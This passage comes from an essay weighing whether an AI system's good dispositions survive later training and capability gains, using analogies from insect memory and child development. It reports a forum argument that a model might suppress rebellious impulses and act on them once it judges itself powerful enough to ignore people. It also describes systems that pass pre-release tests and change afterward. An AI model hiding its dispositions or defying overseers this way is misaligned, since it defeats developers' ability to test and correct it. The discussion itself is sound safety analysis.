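One objection to the hopeful argument is that correct behavior can return without the original disposition, as it does in the nine-year-olds who balance blocks. A developer can reasonably care only about behavior as long as conditions stay the same. But two dispositions that produce the same behavior on every test can produce different behavior in a new situation, and a more capable system will bring about new situations.

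If reorganization tends to leave old dispositions in place, it will also leave undesirable ones. A contributor to the forum discussion *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* suggests that a model trained to play a good character might merely suppress its rebellious impulses, which could resurface once it believed it was powerful enough to ignore people. The same contributor expects that alternating between alignment and capability training could avoid a sudden shift. This would continue the feedback, but it would not reveal what the model had suppressed.

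One objection to the worried argument is that many apparent losses may be failures of retrieval. Poppinga and colleagues acknowledge that their flies might have kept a memory they couldn't use. But for someone relying on an AI system, a good disposition that never affects its behavior is no better than a lost one, unless the developers notice in time to bring it back.

Developers, unlike nature, can also save checkpoints, return to an earlier one and add the missing examples, so what happens to a fly's memory is weak evidence about what they could achieve. Byrnes answers that a test before release samples only the ideas and options the system has at that point. A system that keeps learning for years could pass the test and change later, as people's values can change over decades.

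Both arguments also face the objection that most of the precedents concern memories and skills, while the sharp left turn concerns motives. A moth that avoids an odor has not had to choose between an old loyalty and a new opportunity. The obvious precedent for motives is children growing up. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* makes this comparison, noting that children learn to please their makers but sometimes reject cherished values and develop new ones. This precedent also supports both sides, since many children keep their parents' values and many don't.
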